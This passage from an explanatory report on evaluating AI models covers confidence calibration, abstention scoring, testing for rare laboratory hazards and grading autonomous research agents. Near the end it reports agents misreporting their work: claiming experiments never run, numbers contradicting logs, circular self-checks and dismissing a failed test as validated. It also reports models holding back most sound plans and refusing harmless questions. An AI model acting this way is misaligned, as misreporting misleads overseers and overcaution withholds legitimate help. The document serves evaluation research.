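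The experts also rated their confidence in each answer, but these ratings were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experts were right 12% of the time at the lowest confidence and 30% at the highest. A laboratory that acted on the 20 answers in which they were most confident would have got 6 right, instead of the 15 or 16 it would have got by using their predictability ratings. Confidence in an answer and the predictability of the outcome seem like nearly the same thing, and the study doesn't explain why the predictability ratings worked so much better. Until someone repeats the result, it is safer to say that the experts' predictability ratings were a very good guide to their accuracy than to say that experts know when they are wrong.

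The sample is also small. With only 49 tasks at the top rating, the 80% could plausibly be anything from 66% to 89%. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 experts, so a few people with good judgement or good search habits could account for much of the result at that rating. Experts were also matched to subfields more loosely than it sounds, as zoology is listed among the experts' fields for both quantum physics and organic chemistry.

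The summary that models stayed near 20% slightly understates how informative some models' ratings were. GPT-5.2 was right on 9% of the tasks it rated 2 and 23% of those it rated 4, a difference too large to be due to chance. But much of this difference probably comes from the format of the question. GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 2.8 to tasks that asked for a number and about 3.9 to the others, and it got only 12.5% of the numerical tasks right. Scientists don't need a model's rating to know that exact numbers are hard to predict.

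The five-point scale may have hidden some of the models' ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. On the separate confidence scale, Gemini 3 Pro rated almost every answer a 4 or a 5, and those answers were right 25% and 26% of the time, respectively. ChemBench also used a five-point scale, with similarly poor results. A model that could state any probability from 0% to 100% might distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

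### Newer models, asked for a probability

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real biological hypotheses, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answers come from published data on drugs, on switching genes off, and on links between genes and human traits. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any in SciPredict, though stronger ones have since appeared.

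Both models ranked hypotheses by likelihood better than chance. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the higher probability to the true one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But the probabilities they gave were mostly too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

The test's design may explain part of this. Igoe and colleagues balanced the hypotheses so that half were true, unlike in the original data, so a model that expects most proposed effects to be absent will look too sceptical. When they told the models to start from a 50% chance that a hypothesis was true, calibration improved modestly but the ranking got worse.

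The newer models do better than SciPredict's results would suggest, but the two studies used different tasks. Weighing 16 related results is easier than predicting an outcome from a description of the set-up alone. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The models' high confidence on SciPredict's very hard tasks fits this pattern. A laboratory that measures calibration on routine plans should therefore expect worse calibration on unusual ones, which are often the plans that matter.

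Igoe and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities afterwards, by fitting a rule that maps the probability a model gives to how often it is right. In the simplest case, if a laboratory finds that model C is right 79% of the time when it gives a probability of 99%, the laboratory can read every "99%" as 79%. This removes the calibration error but doesn't help the officer choose which plans to read, because all of C's plans still have the same number. The correction also needs a set of cases with known answers, which a laboratory has to collect anyway to test the model.

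### Agreement across repeated answers

A tester can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times, instead of relying on the confidence the model states. If 12 of 16 replies give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer counts as 75%. The idea is that a model's answers tend to be consistent when it has learned the fact and to vary when it is making them up.

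Matta and colleagues compared this signal with stated confidence on 1,500 factual questions, using one open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They also tested a third signal, the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked to verify its answer.

| Signal | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Calibration error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 56% | 0.778 |
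| Probability of "true" | 60% | 0.700 |
| Agreement across 16 replies | 83% | 0.251 |

The model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, because it was nearly always close to certainty. Agreement distinguished them much better, but its calibration error was still large, and rewording a question changed the agreement by 16 percentage points on average.

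Agreement also broke a basic rule of probability. Some questions have two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Supplying the answer to the first step can only make the rest easier, so confidence should rise or stay the same, but it fell in 31% of cases.

These were questions about general facts, and the result may not carry over to science. Checking for agreement can't catch an error that a model makes every time, and most of o1's errors on GPQA Diamond were probably like that. Sehwag and colleagues ran each model three times on SciPredict but report only the averages and their spread, so we can't tell whether a model's answers agreed more often when they were right. Asking 16 times also costs 16 times as much, which matters little for a procedure that takes a chemist a week but more for screening a million compounds.

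### Making "I don't know" worth saying

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that an experiment is needed. Most of the benchmarks described so far, including ChemBench, score it the same as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a model has a chance *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model gets its best average score by always guessing.

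In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that this helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. Developers compare models on such tests and train them to do well, so they end up rewarding models for guessing rather than leaving a question blank. Kalai and colleagues proposed changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, rather than adding separate tests of honesty that a developer could ignore. The instructions would state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model could work out when to abstain.

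Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points. Answering then earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 0 only if

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With four options and a penalty of one-third of a point, blind guessing earns nothing on average. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. In the table, each of the laboratory's three models answers whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold.

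| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if surer than | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 920 | 794 | 794 |
| 3 | 75% | 680 | 576 | 176 |
| 9 | 90% | 200 | 540 | −1,060 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 480 | −3,120 |

Model A scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. Model B overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 4.4 points, and at a penalty of 19 model A should decline every plan. Model C scores very badly because it reports 99% confidence and never abstains. Because the right penalty depends on the use, a single ranking of models for all laboratories would be misleading.

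On SciPredict, with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the experts would have lost 241 points by answering everything. If they had answered only the tasks they rated 5, they would have gained 25. Gemini 3 Pro would have lost about 62 points on the tasks it rated highest, and would have done best by declining all 405. A penalty can encourage a model to decline tasks it is likely to get wrong, but it can't make the model better at identifying them.

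An error rate reported alone can make a cautious model look better than it is. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has an error rate of zero. Testers should therefore always report the error rate together with the share of questions the model answered.

The Brier score rewards honesty without any threshold. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

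*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so stating anything other than the true chance makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Igoe and colleagues used it to train an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewarding the model with 1 minus the squared error of each stated probability. The trained versions had Brier scores below 0.25 in all three areas of biology. One version, trained with a related rule, scored 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, better than either of the much larger commercial models. When choosing which experiment to run next, a trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best commercial one.

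This suggests that unreliable confidence estimates are partly a result of training and that developers could improve them. However, the improvement may not fully carry over to new areas. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed sensibly scaled, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

### Setting a threshold in the laboratory

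The laboratory could ask its model for a probability with each of the 200 test plans, but it has to specify what the probability refers to. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a paper on scientific agents, argues that confidence must refer to something clear and be tied to an explicit rule for when to act, ask for help or gather more evidence. "95% sure" could mean that the plan is safe to carry out, or that the model has named every hazard in it. These probabilities differ because a plan can be safe even if the model missed a minor hazard, and only the first is relevant to whether the officer can skip the plan.

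It should also ask for confidence as a number, because words are hard to score. One officer may read "this looks fine" as near certainty and another as a polite guess. The usual corrections for miscalibration adjust numbers but leave the wording unchanged. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* tries to fix this by making the model's sentences reflect a corrected probability.

The laboratory could then use 100 of the plans to choose a threshold and the other 100 to test it. If it used the same plans for both, it would tend to pick a threshold that happened to fall just above a few errors, and the error rate would look lower than it is. Suppose the laboratory chooses 95%, and in the second hundred the model is at least that confident on 58 plans and misjudges one of them. The measured error rate is under 2%, but with so few plans the true rate could be as high as 9%. Over a year, the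 officer would leave about 580 plans unread, and the model could have misjudged between almost none and about 50 of them.

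## Testing for rare and dangerous errors

An accuracy score gives a needless warning and a missed hazard the same weight, so when hazards are rare, a model can score well without catching any. Suppose 50 of the laboratory's 1,000 plans contain a serious hazard. A program that answers "safe" every time misses all 50 but is right about the other 950, so it scores 95%, higher than the language model's 92%.

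Serious hazards are also too rare for an ordinary test to measure how often a model misses them. A random sample of 200 plans would contain only about 10 hazardous ones. A model that misses 4% of hazards has a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of catching all 10, and a model that misses 20% still has an 11% chance.

A laboratory testing for rare and dangerous errors has to collect hazardous cases on purpose. It can use plans that its safety officers stopped, reports of near misses, and incidents at other sites. A chemist can also take a safe plan and change one fact to make it dangerous.

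### Misses, false alarms and severity

A miss is a hazardous plan that the model clears, and a false alarm is a safe plan that it flags. Testers should report both the share of hazardous plans missed and the share of safe plans flagged, because a model can avoid all misses by flagging every plan, or all false alarms by flagging none.

Suppose the laboratory tests its model on 100 hazardous plans and 100 safe ones, and the model misses 4 hazards and raises 20 false alarms. It flags 116 plans, 83% of them correctly. In an ordinary year, with 50 hazardous plans and 950 safe ones, the same rates would give 48 correct flags and 190 false alarms, so 20% of the flags would be correct. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate carry over from a test with extra hazards to ordinary work, provided the cases are similar, but the share of correct flags and the accuracy don't, because they depend on the proportion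 of plans that are hazardous.

Refusing to answer a harmless question is also a false alarm. *SafeSci* is a set of about 250,000 test questions from seven scientific fields. It separates safety knowledge that a model should share, such as first aid after a chemical spill, from requests it should refuse. The 24 models in that study refused harmless questions to varying degrees.

Misses also differ in severity. In the table, the penalty is 1 point for a false alarm, 10 for missing a minor hazard, and either 100 or 1,000 for missing a hazard that could injure someone.

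| | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 plans | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| False alarms | 70 | 30 | 300 |
| Minor hazards missed | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| Serious hazards missed | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total cost, serious miss = 100 | 260 | 980 | 300 |
| Total cost, serious miss = 1,000 | 1,160 | 5,480 | 300 |

D and E are equally accurate, but E does about four or five times as much harm. F is by far the least accurate, but it is the best of the three if a serious miss carries a penalty of more than 140 points. Since the choice between D and F depends on the weights, the laboratory should set them before it sees any results.

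Rabanser and colleagues give each violation of an agent's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. To calculate a safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. One violation of the most severe kind counts as much as four of the mildest. That range is too narrow for a chemistry laboratory, where the consequences of an error can range from a wasted afternoon to a death.

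Average scores can hide severe errors even when experts have marked which criteria are critical. *HealthCraft* (2026) tests models on emergency medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.63 but failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of its runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.55 and did so in 34% of its runs.

### LabSafety Bench

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, compared 19 models on quiz questions and on open descriptions of laboratory situations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2026, but the models date from around the end of 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

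The test has 765 multiple-choice questions based on the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It also has 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open tasks, in which the model has to name the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe step.

GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 87%. An early version of the paper reported that the model outscored the human participants. No model scored above 70% on identifying hazards in the scenarios. Closed models, which had done well on the multiple-choice questions, had no clear advantage over open ones at identifying hazards.

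A multiple-choice question about a spill mentions the spill, but the scenarios have no answer options and don't point out the hazards, of which there may be several. If a situation has five hazards and a model has an independent 70% chance of noticing each, it notices all five only 17% of the time. The models also did poorly on ChemBench's safety questions, but most of those questions stated their subject, so they didn't test whether a model would notice a hazard by itself.

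Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, is an obvious remedy, but the added text may distract the model. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, highlights the paper's results on such remedies and warns in its subtitle that retrieval "isn't a seatbelt". For example, a model given three pages on a solvent's flammability may focus on fire and overlook a blocked vent. A laboratory that plans to attach its safety manual to each request should therefore test the model with and without the manual.

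Further training seems more promising. SafeSci found that training models on its 1.5 million additional examples made them significantly safer on its tests. But a model trained on one set of safety questions may improve mainly on questions of that type, so the laboratory would still need to check the result with its own hazardous plans.

### Laboratory scenes seen by a robot

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on images from real laboratories. A robot photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on its head, torso and both wrists. Each of the 164 tasks combines these views with an instruction, such as to approach a bottle. The model answers multiple-choice questions about the scene. In a more open task, it then picks the hazards from a list, rates the danger from 0 to 3, and plans what the robot should do. At level 2 the robot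 should stop and alert someone, and at level 3 it should refuse the instruction.

Sun and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 32% from the multiple-choice questions to the open tasks. The published scores show that this means 32 percentage points, from about 71% to 39%. GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points, from 76.4% to 53.7%.

Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. The open score averages ten measures, and six of them compare the model's list of hazards or risk patterns with the experts' list, so the model loses points for extra items as well as missing ones. But trained people took the same test and their score fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%, so stricter marking can't explain most of the models' drop.

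The multiple-choice scores were also a poor guide to how well models rated the most dangerous scenes. The percentages are consistent with a total of 70 scenes at levels 2 and 3. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score, 78.5%, but rated 32 of the 70 scenes too low. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, scored 77.7% and rated 10 too low, while GPT-5.2 rated 23 too low. Rating a level 3 scene as level 2 counts as too low, although the robot would still stop. With only 70 scenes, GPT-5.2's true rate of these errors could be anywhere from about 22% to 45%, but the gap between o3 and GPT-5 mini is too large to be due to chance.

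GPT-5 mini may simply be more cautious about everything. Checking this would require its ratings of the milder scenes, but Sun and colleagues report those separately only for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Those two models each gave 386 wrong answers out of 1,439 on the quiz and rated danger correctly almost equally often. Claude gave a usable rating for only 157 scenes, a count calculated from the published percentages.

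| | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings, all scenes | 113 of 164 (69%) | 109 of 157 (69%) |
| Too low, all scenes | 35 | 18 |
| Too high, all scenes | 16 | 30 |
| Too low, levels 2 and 3 | 20 of 70 (29%) | 18 of 68 (26%) |
| Too high, levels 0 and 1 | 15 of 94 (16%) | 29 of 89 (33%) |

Claude and GPT-4o did about equally badly in the dangerous scenes. Claude looks safer over all scenes because it underrated danger about half as often, but 15 of GPT-4o's 17 extra underratings were in the milder scenes. Claude also overrated twice as large a share of the mild scenes as GPT-4o did. Counting misses and false alarms separately is therefore not enough if the misses include scenes where an underrating does little harm.

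Many of the errors arose when the models interpreted images. The models tended to overlook transparent objects such as glass bottles, which matter a great deal to safety, and GPT-4o answered only 57% of the questions about symbols correctly. Sharper images helped models recognise hazard symbols and glassware. Removing the explicit safety rules from the instructions made the models perform substantially worse on safety. A laboratory can therefore scan its drawings at high resolution and include its safety rules in the instructions.

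Models can also support a correct verdict with invented evidence. In an example from *PolyReal* (2026), a benchmark of work in polymer science, o3 correctly warned about large bottles of flammable and toxic solvent on a bench. It then added details that weren't there, such as a heating mantle. A safety officer might go looking for the heater and overlook a real hazard. Testers should therefore grade each hazard a model names as well as its verdict.

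### Plans with one fact changed

*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the invented laboratory's problem. In November 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 models on judging whether a planned synthesis could go ahead. It paired procedures from 34 published papers with local records, written for the study, of the reagents, equipment and safety controls available for the run. Each case had three versions that differed in a single record, which confirmed a condition the plan needed, left it open, or contradicted the plan.

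Suppose a plan calls for a fixed volume of a reagent solution. If the batch certificate gives the expected concentration, the plan can go ahead. If it gives a lower concentration, so that the same volume supplies only 42% of the required amount, the reviewer should reject the plan. If the certificate omits the concentration, the reviewer should ask for it. Some errors in this test would injure someone, while others would only waste a batch.

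Zhang and colleagues compared three systems. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the whole case in one reply. In the second, a committee of models took specialist roles, such as toxicology and fire safety. In the third, called ChemTriage, a cheaper model listed each requirement beside the local records that supported it. If that model found an explicit requirement unmet or unresolved, the review ended. Otherwise, Sol reviewed the case again.

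| | Sol alone | Committee | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans held back | 27 of 32 (84%) | 14 of 29 (48%) | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Unsound or incomplete plans approved | 4 of 64 (6%) | 17 of 55 (31%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |

(The second row covers cases that both ChemTriage and the system in question completed.)

Sol's low miss rate is weak evidence of skill, because Sol held back most plans, whether or not they were sound. It asked for more information on 84.8% of the incomplete plans and 81.2% of the sound ones. The difference between these rates is called Youden's *J*, and a model that held back plans at random would score about 0. Sol scored 3.6 points and ChemTriage 23.1. ChemTriage approved more than twice as many sound plans as Sol, and the two models' counts of wrong approvals differed by only two, which is well within the range of chance. Even so, a laboratory using ChemTriage would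 have had to recheck most of its sound plans.

Ordinary software caused some of the committee's wrong approvals. In one case, the model in charge rejected the plan, but a program that combined the reports discarded the model's objections because they weren't in the expected form, then approved the plan by default. Zhang and colleagues replayed the case with "approve", "ask" and "reject" as the model's verdict, and the program approved the plan all three times. A laboratory can easily run the same test by feeding a known rejection into the last step of its system and checking that the output is still a rejection.

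A model could also identify missing values when asked about them separately, yet approve a plan that lacked one. When Sol and the cheaper model each judged a single quantity, they identified all 16 missing values. When Sol reviewed a whole plan, it approved 5 of 24 cases that left out the decisive value, even when it had to list the requirements one by one. Sol approved 2 when the record stated that the value was missing. Short questions about single hazards will therefore make a model look safer than it is on complete plans.

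The wording of cases made by changing one fact may reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the changed records without the plans, and it predicted the correct decision in 92 of 102 cases. A laboratory that plants hazards in its old plans should have a second chemist rewrite the changed passages and write some harmless changes in the same style.

### How many hazardous cases are enough

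Suppose a model catches every hazard in a test of *n* independent cases. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

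*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model misses none of n hazardous cases, a laboratory can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The laboratory therefore needs about 300 hazardous cases without a miss to claim a miss rate under 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one under 0.1%. With one miss, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the laboratory would need roughly 470 cases to claim a rate under 1%.

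A model's true miss rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. If the laboratory keeps slightly altering a failed model and retesting until a version passes, it may end up choosing an unsafe model that passed by luck.

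The laboratory's model missed 4 of the 100 hazardous plans. The exact 95% range for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 10%. If the true rate were 1%, the model would rarely miss as many as 4 in 100, and if it were 10%, it would rarely miss as few as 4. With 50 hazardous plans a year, the model would miss about two a year on the central estimate, but it could miss as few as one every two years or as many as five a year. Whether the laboratory can accept this depends on what else would catch the hazard before someone got hurt.

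The rule applies to independent cases, and test builders often have fewer of those than their total number of results. In a follow-up to their main test, Zhang and colleagues had two systems review plans in which a quantity contradicted the requirements. Each system made 72 reviews without a wrong approval. Those reviews covered only 8 published procedures, with the quantity in each written in three ways and each version reviewed three times. The limit is near 4% if all 72 reviews are independent, but it rises to 31% if a model that handles one version of a procedure nearly always handles the others, because the test then has only 8 independent cases. The true limit is probably between these figures. The same systems approved only 14% to 19% of the sound plans in this test, so they avoided wrong approvals in large part because they rarely approved any plan.

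The 300 cases must also resemble the hazards the laboratory will face. A collection of 300 storage errors would show little about pressure or ventilation, and no collection includes hazards nobody has thought of. At 50 hazardous plans a year, the laboratory would need six years to gather 300 from its own work, so it would probably have to pool cases with other sites.

Testing alone can't show that a model meets the safety standards of the most dangerous industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest class requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that a hazard screen meets this limit would take 300,000 test cases with no dangerous failures.

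### Right on average and right every time

Two models that both catch 96% of hazards on average can fail in very different ways. Suppose models G and H each screen 100 hazardous plans five times. G misses the same four plans every time, while H has a 4% chance of missing each plan on each run.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Caught per run, on average | 96 | 96 |
| Caught in all five runs | 96 | 82 |
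| Caught in at least one run | 96 | 100 |

G is the more consistent model, but H is easier to make safe. The laboratory could run H five times on each plan and send the plan to the officer if any run flags it. This would catch almost every hazard in the example. It would also add false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of safe plans at random on each run would flag 23% of them at least once in five runs. Running G repeatedly would not help with its four plans, because G gets them wrong every time.

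For *T* tasks and *k* runs, the share of tasks that a model gets right every time is

(1 / *T*) × Σ *p_t*ᵏ

where *p_t* is its chance of success on task *t*. Testers often call this "pass^k". As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, it equals the single-run success rate raised to the power *k* if the runs of a task are independent, but real runs often depart from this. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty causes a second departure, as it did on VIALS-AA.

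*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs and solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by success in all 20 runs, so the measure a buyer chooses could change which model comes out best.

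The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time also appears in technical work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. One set-up of Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. The higher figure is relevant to an engineer who can recognise a correct simulation, and the lower one to an engineer who will use whatever the model produces.

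Some errors behave like model G's. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times on each of its multi-stage analysis tasks. On each task in its "stop" group, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. Rerunning Astra on such tasks would have shown a laboratory only that the failures weren't bad luck.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. A model may catch a hazard every time one chemist writes "waste bottle" but overlook it when another writes "the container under the hood". Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing a model's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1.

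This ratio can hide hazards that the model misses in only one wording. Suppose a model catches 96 of 100 hazardous plans in the original wording and 96 in a new one. The ratio is 1, but if the model missed a different four plans each time, it missed eight in one wording or the other. The laboratory should compare the answers plan by plan.

When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the decisive record in 36 cases without changing the chemistry, ChemTriage's correct decisions rose from 24 to 25. This net change doesn't show how many individual decisions switched. In their test of quantities, each system changed its decision across three identical runs on 7 of the 64 plans, or 11%, even though they had set the models' randomness to zero. A laboratory therefore can't assume that this setting will give it the same answer twice.

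Testers should also include changes that ought to change the answer. For *LabOPBench*, researchers replaced the images in 100 questions with images from other experiments, and the average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The drop shows that the models were using the images, but they still earned about half of their usual points without the right ones, presumably by giving advice that suits many experiments. The chemistry laboratory could attach the wrong data sheet to some of its plans and see whether the model points out the mismatch. If the model's comments are the same as with the right data sheet, they weren't based on it.

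The laboratory could write each of its 100 hazardous plans in three ways and run each version twice, for 600 answers. It should count a hazard as caught only if the model flags it in all six answers, unless the laboratory will also use several runs per plan in daily work. The sample size for the miss rate is still 100, because the 600 answers concern only 100 hazards.

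## Testing agents that carry out research

When a model screens a plan, the laboratory can compare its verdict with an answer key. An agent that carries out research produces something larger, such as an analysis of a dataset or a finished paper, and there is no answer key if nobody has answered the research question before. Readers also see only the write-up, so if it reports five experiments, they can't tell whether the agent ran all five or only four.

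Reading a finished paper closely may not reveal whether an automated research system used bad research practices. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for such practices, including picking favourable datasets and reporting only the experiments that turned out well. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Given the code and the logs (records of what the programs did) as well, it was right 74% of the time. Both systems they studied had also sometimes used only part of the data, or data they had generated themselves, without mentioning it in the paper.

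### Fifteen unpublished research directions

To grade research that has no reference answer, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists to state in advance what a good paper would have to show. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half are exploratory like this one, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

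Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a specification that listed what to keep fixed, what the agent could choose, which files to hand in, and rules of conduct. One rule was that every number in the agent's paper must be traceable to a log. Six of the projects came with eight high-end graphics processors, and the others with an ordinary server. The agents could use the internet and had no time limit. Early versions often stopped before finishing, so Lee and colleagues allowed up to five rounds in which an agent reviewed its work and continued.

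A paper had to meet three conditions. Integrity means the paper contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims. Completeness means the agent submitted everything the specification required, including the records. Sufficiency means the results reach the standard the scientist set. Claude Opus 5 drafted specifications and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the edited version requires it on at least four. The specification given to the agents listed all the criteria, so none of them failed because of a hidden requirement.

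### No paper met all three conditions

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient. The table also shows how many papers passed each condition when they had to meet only 90% of its criteria.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers with full integrity (of 15) | Integrity at 90% | Completeness at 90% | Sufficiency at 90% |
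|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others, each | 54–65% | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. Reported numbers contradicted the records in 85 papers, and 68 papers described work that the agent had never done. Many of the discrepancies were small. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. Such errors make the work look slightly more thorough than it was, and readers could not detect them from the paper alone. Cruder cheating was rare, and only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into its code.

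Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out how the agents had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the first, so the check reported "41/41" complete although four planned experiments had never started. Fable kept relying on this check in later reviews, so the extra rounds of review didn't help.

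In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 compared two versions of the same formula and set 0.0001 as the largest acceptable difference. The versions differed by 0.00012, so its test printed "FAIL". The agent attributed this to rounding in the output file and called the formula validated. The explanation may have been right, but the agent could have tested it by printing more digits. Later in the same run, it wrote "I must cut scope and shorten cascades" ("cascades" were the simulations it was running), although nobody had set a time limit. Lee and colleagues found this kind of unauthorised cut in 21 of the 64 runs.

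In 34 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but carried on without fixing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the old one on the full dataset and on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent made these results the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the scientist had asked for a better method. But a reader can still make a sound decision if the paper reports that a method didn't work. That is much harder if the paper claims an experiment that never took place.

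### How much depends on the grading

Under the strict rule, a paper fails on integrity if it misses a single criterion. Each paper has about 18 integrity criteria, so small failure rates compound, as they do in a chain of answers. If failures are independent, about 70% of papers will pass for an agent that meets 98% of the criteria, 15% for one that meets 90%, and fewer than one in 2,000 for one that meets 65%.

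At the 90% threshold, a typical paper can miss one integrity criterion and still pass. Claude Opus 5.5's count of passing papers rises from 4 to 9, so its strict score is a poor measure of how serious its failures were. The six weakest agents still have no passing papers, so strict scoring doesn't explain their result. The table also shows that at most 8 of the 135 papers could have met all three conditions at 90%, because GPT-6 Astra had 4 sufficient papers, Opus 5.5 had 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only 1 complete one.

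Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there is no human baseline. Scientists might also do badly under such a rule. The program statcheck, which recomputes statistics in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistency in about half of them.

More papers fell short on the required files or records (128) than on the scientific targets (83). A laboratory may not mind a missing plan file, but without logs it can't check a result that looks good.

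GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and also wrote the best-scoring ones, so it may have favoured its own work. It graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if it was marked as met at least three times. To test this grading, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to review three papers each, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which agent had written which.

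| What the experts commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the scientist's goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This is good evidence that the judge finds the faults that experts find, but weaker evidence that it is fair. The comparison starts from the experts' criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper on every criterion would also agree with them. The experts commented on the papers without tracing numbers through the logs, so their reviews hardly test the integrity verdicts. They read no papers by GPT-6 Astra.

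Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested the integrity verdicts more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22. Opus 5.5 passed 7 of the 24 papers that Astra had failed and 5 of the 6 that Astra had passed. If these rates held for all 135 papers, Opus 5.5 would have failed about 84, compared with Astra's 114. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on the judge, though most papers would fail under either.

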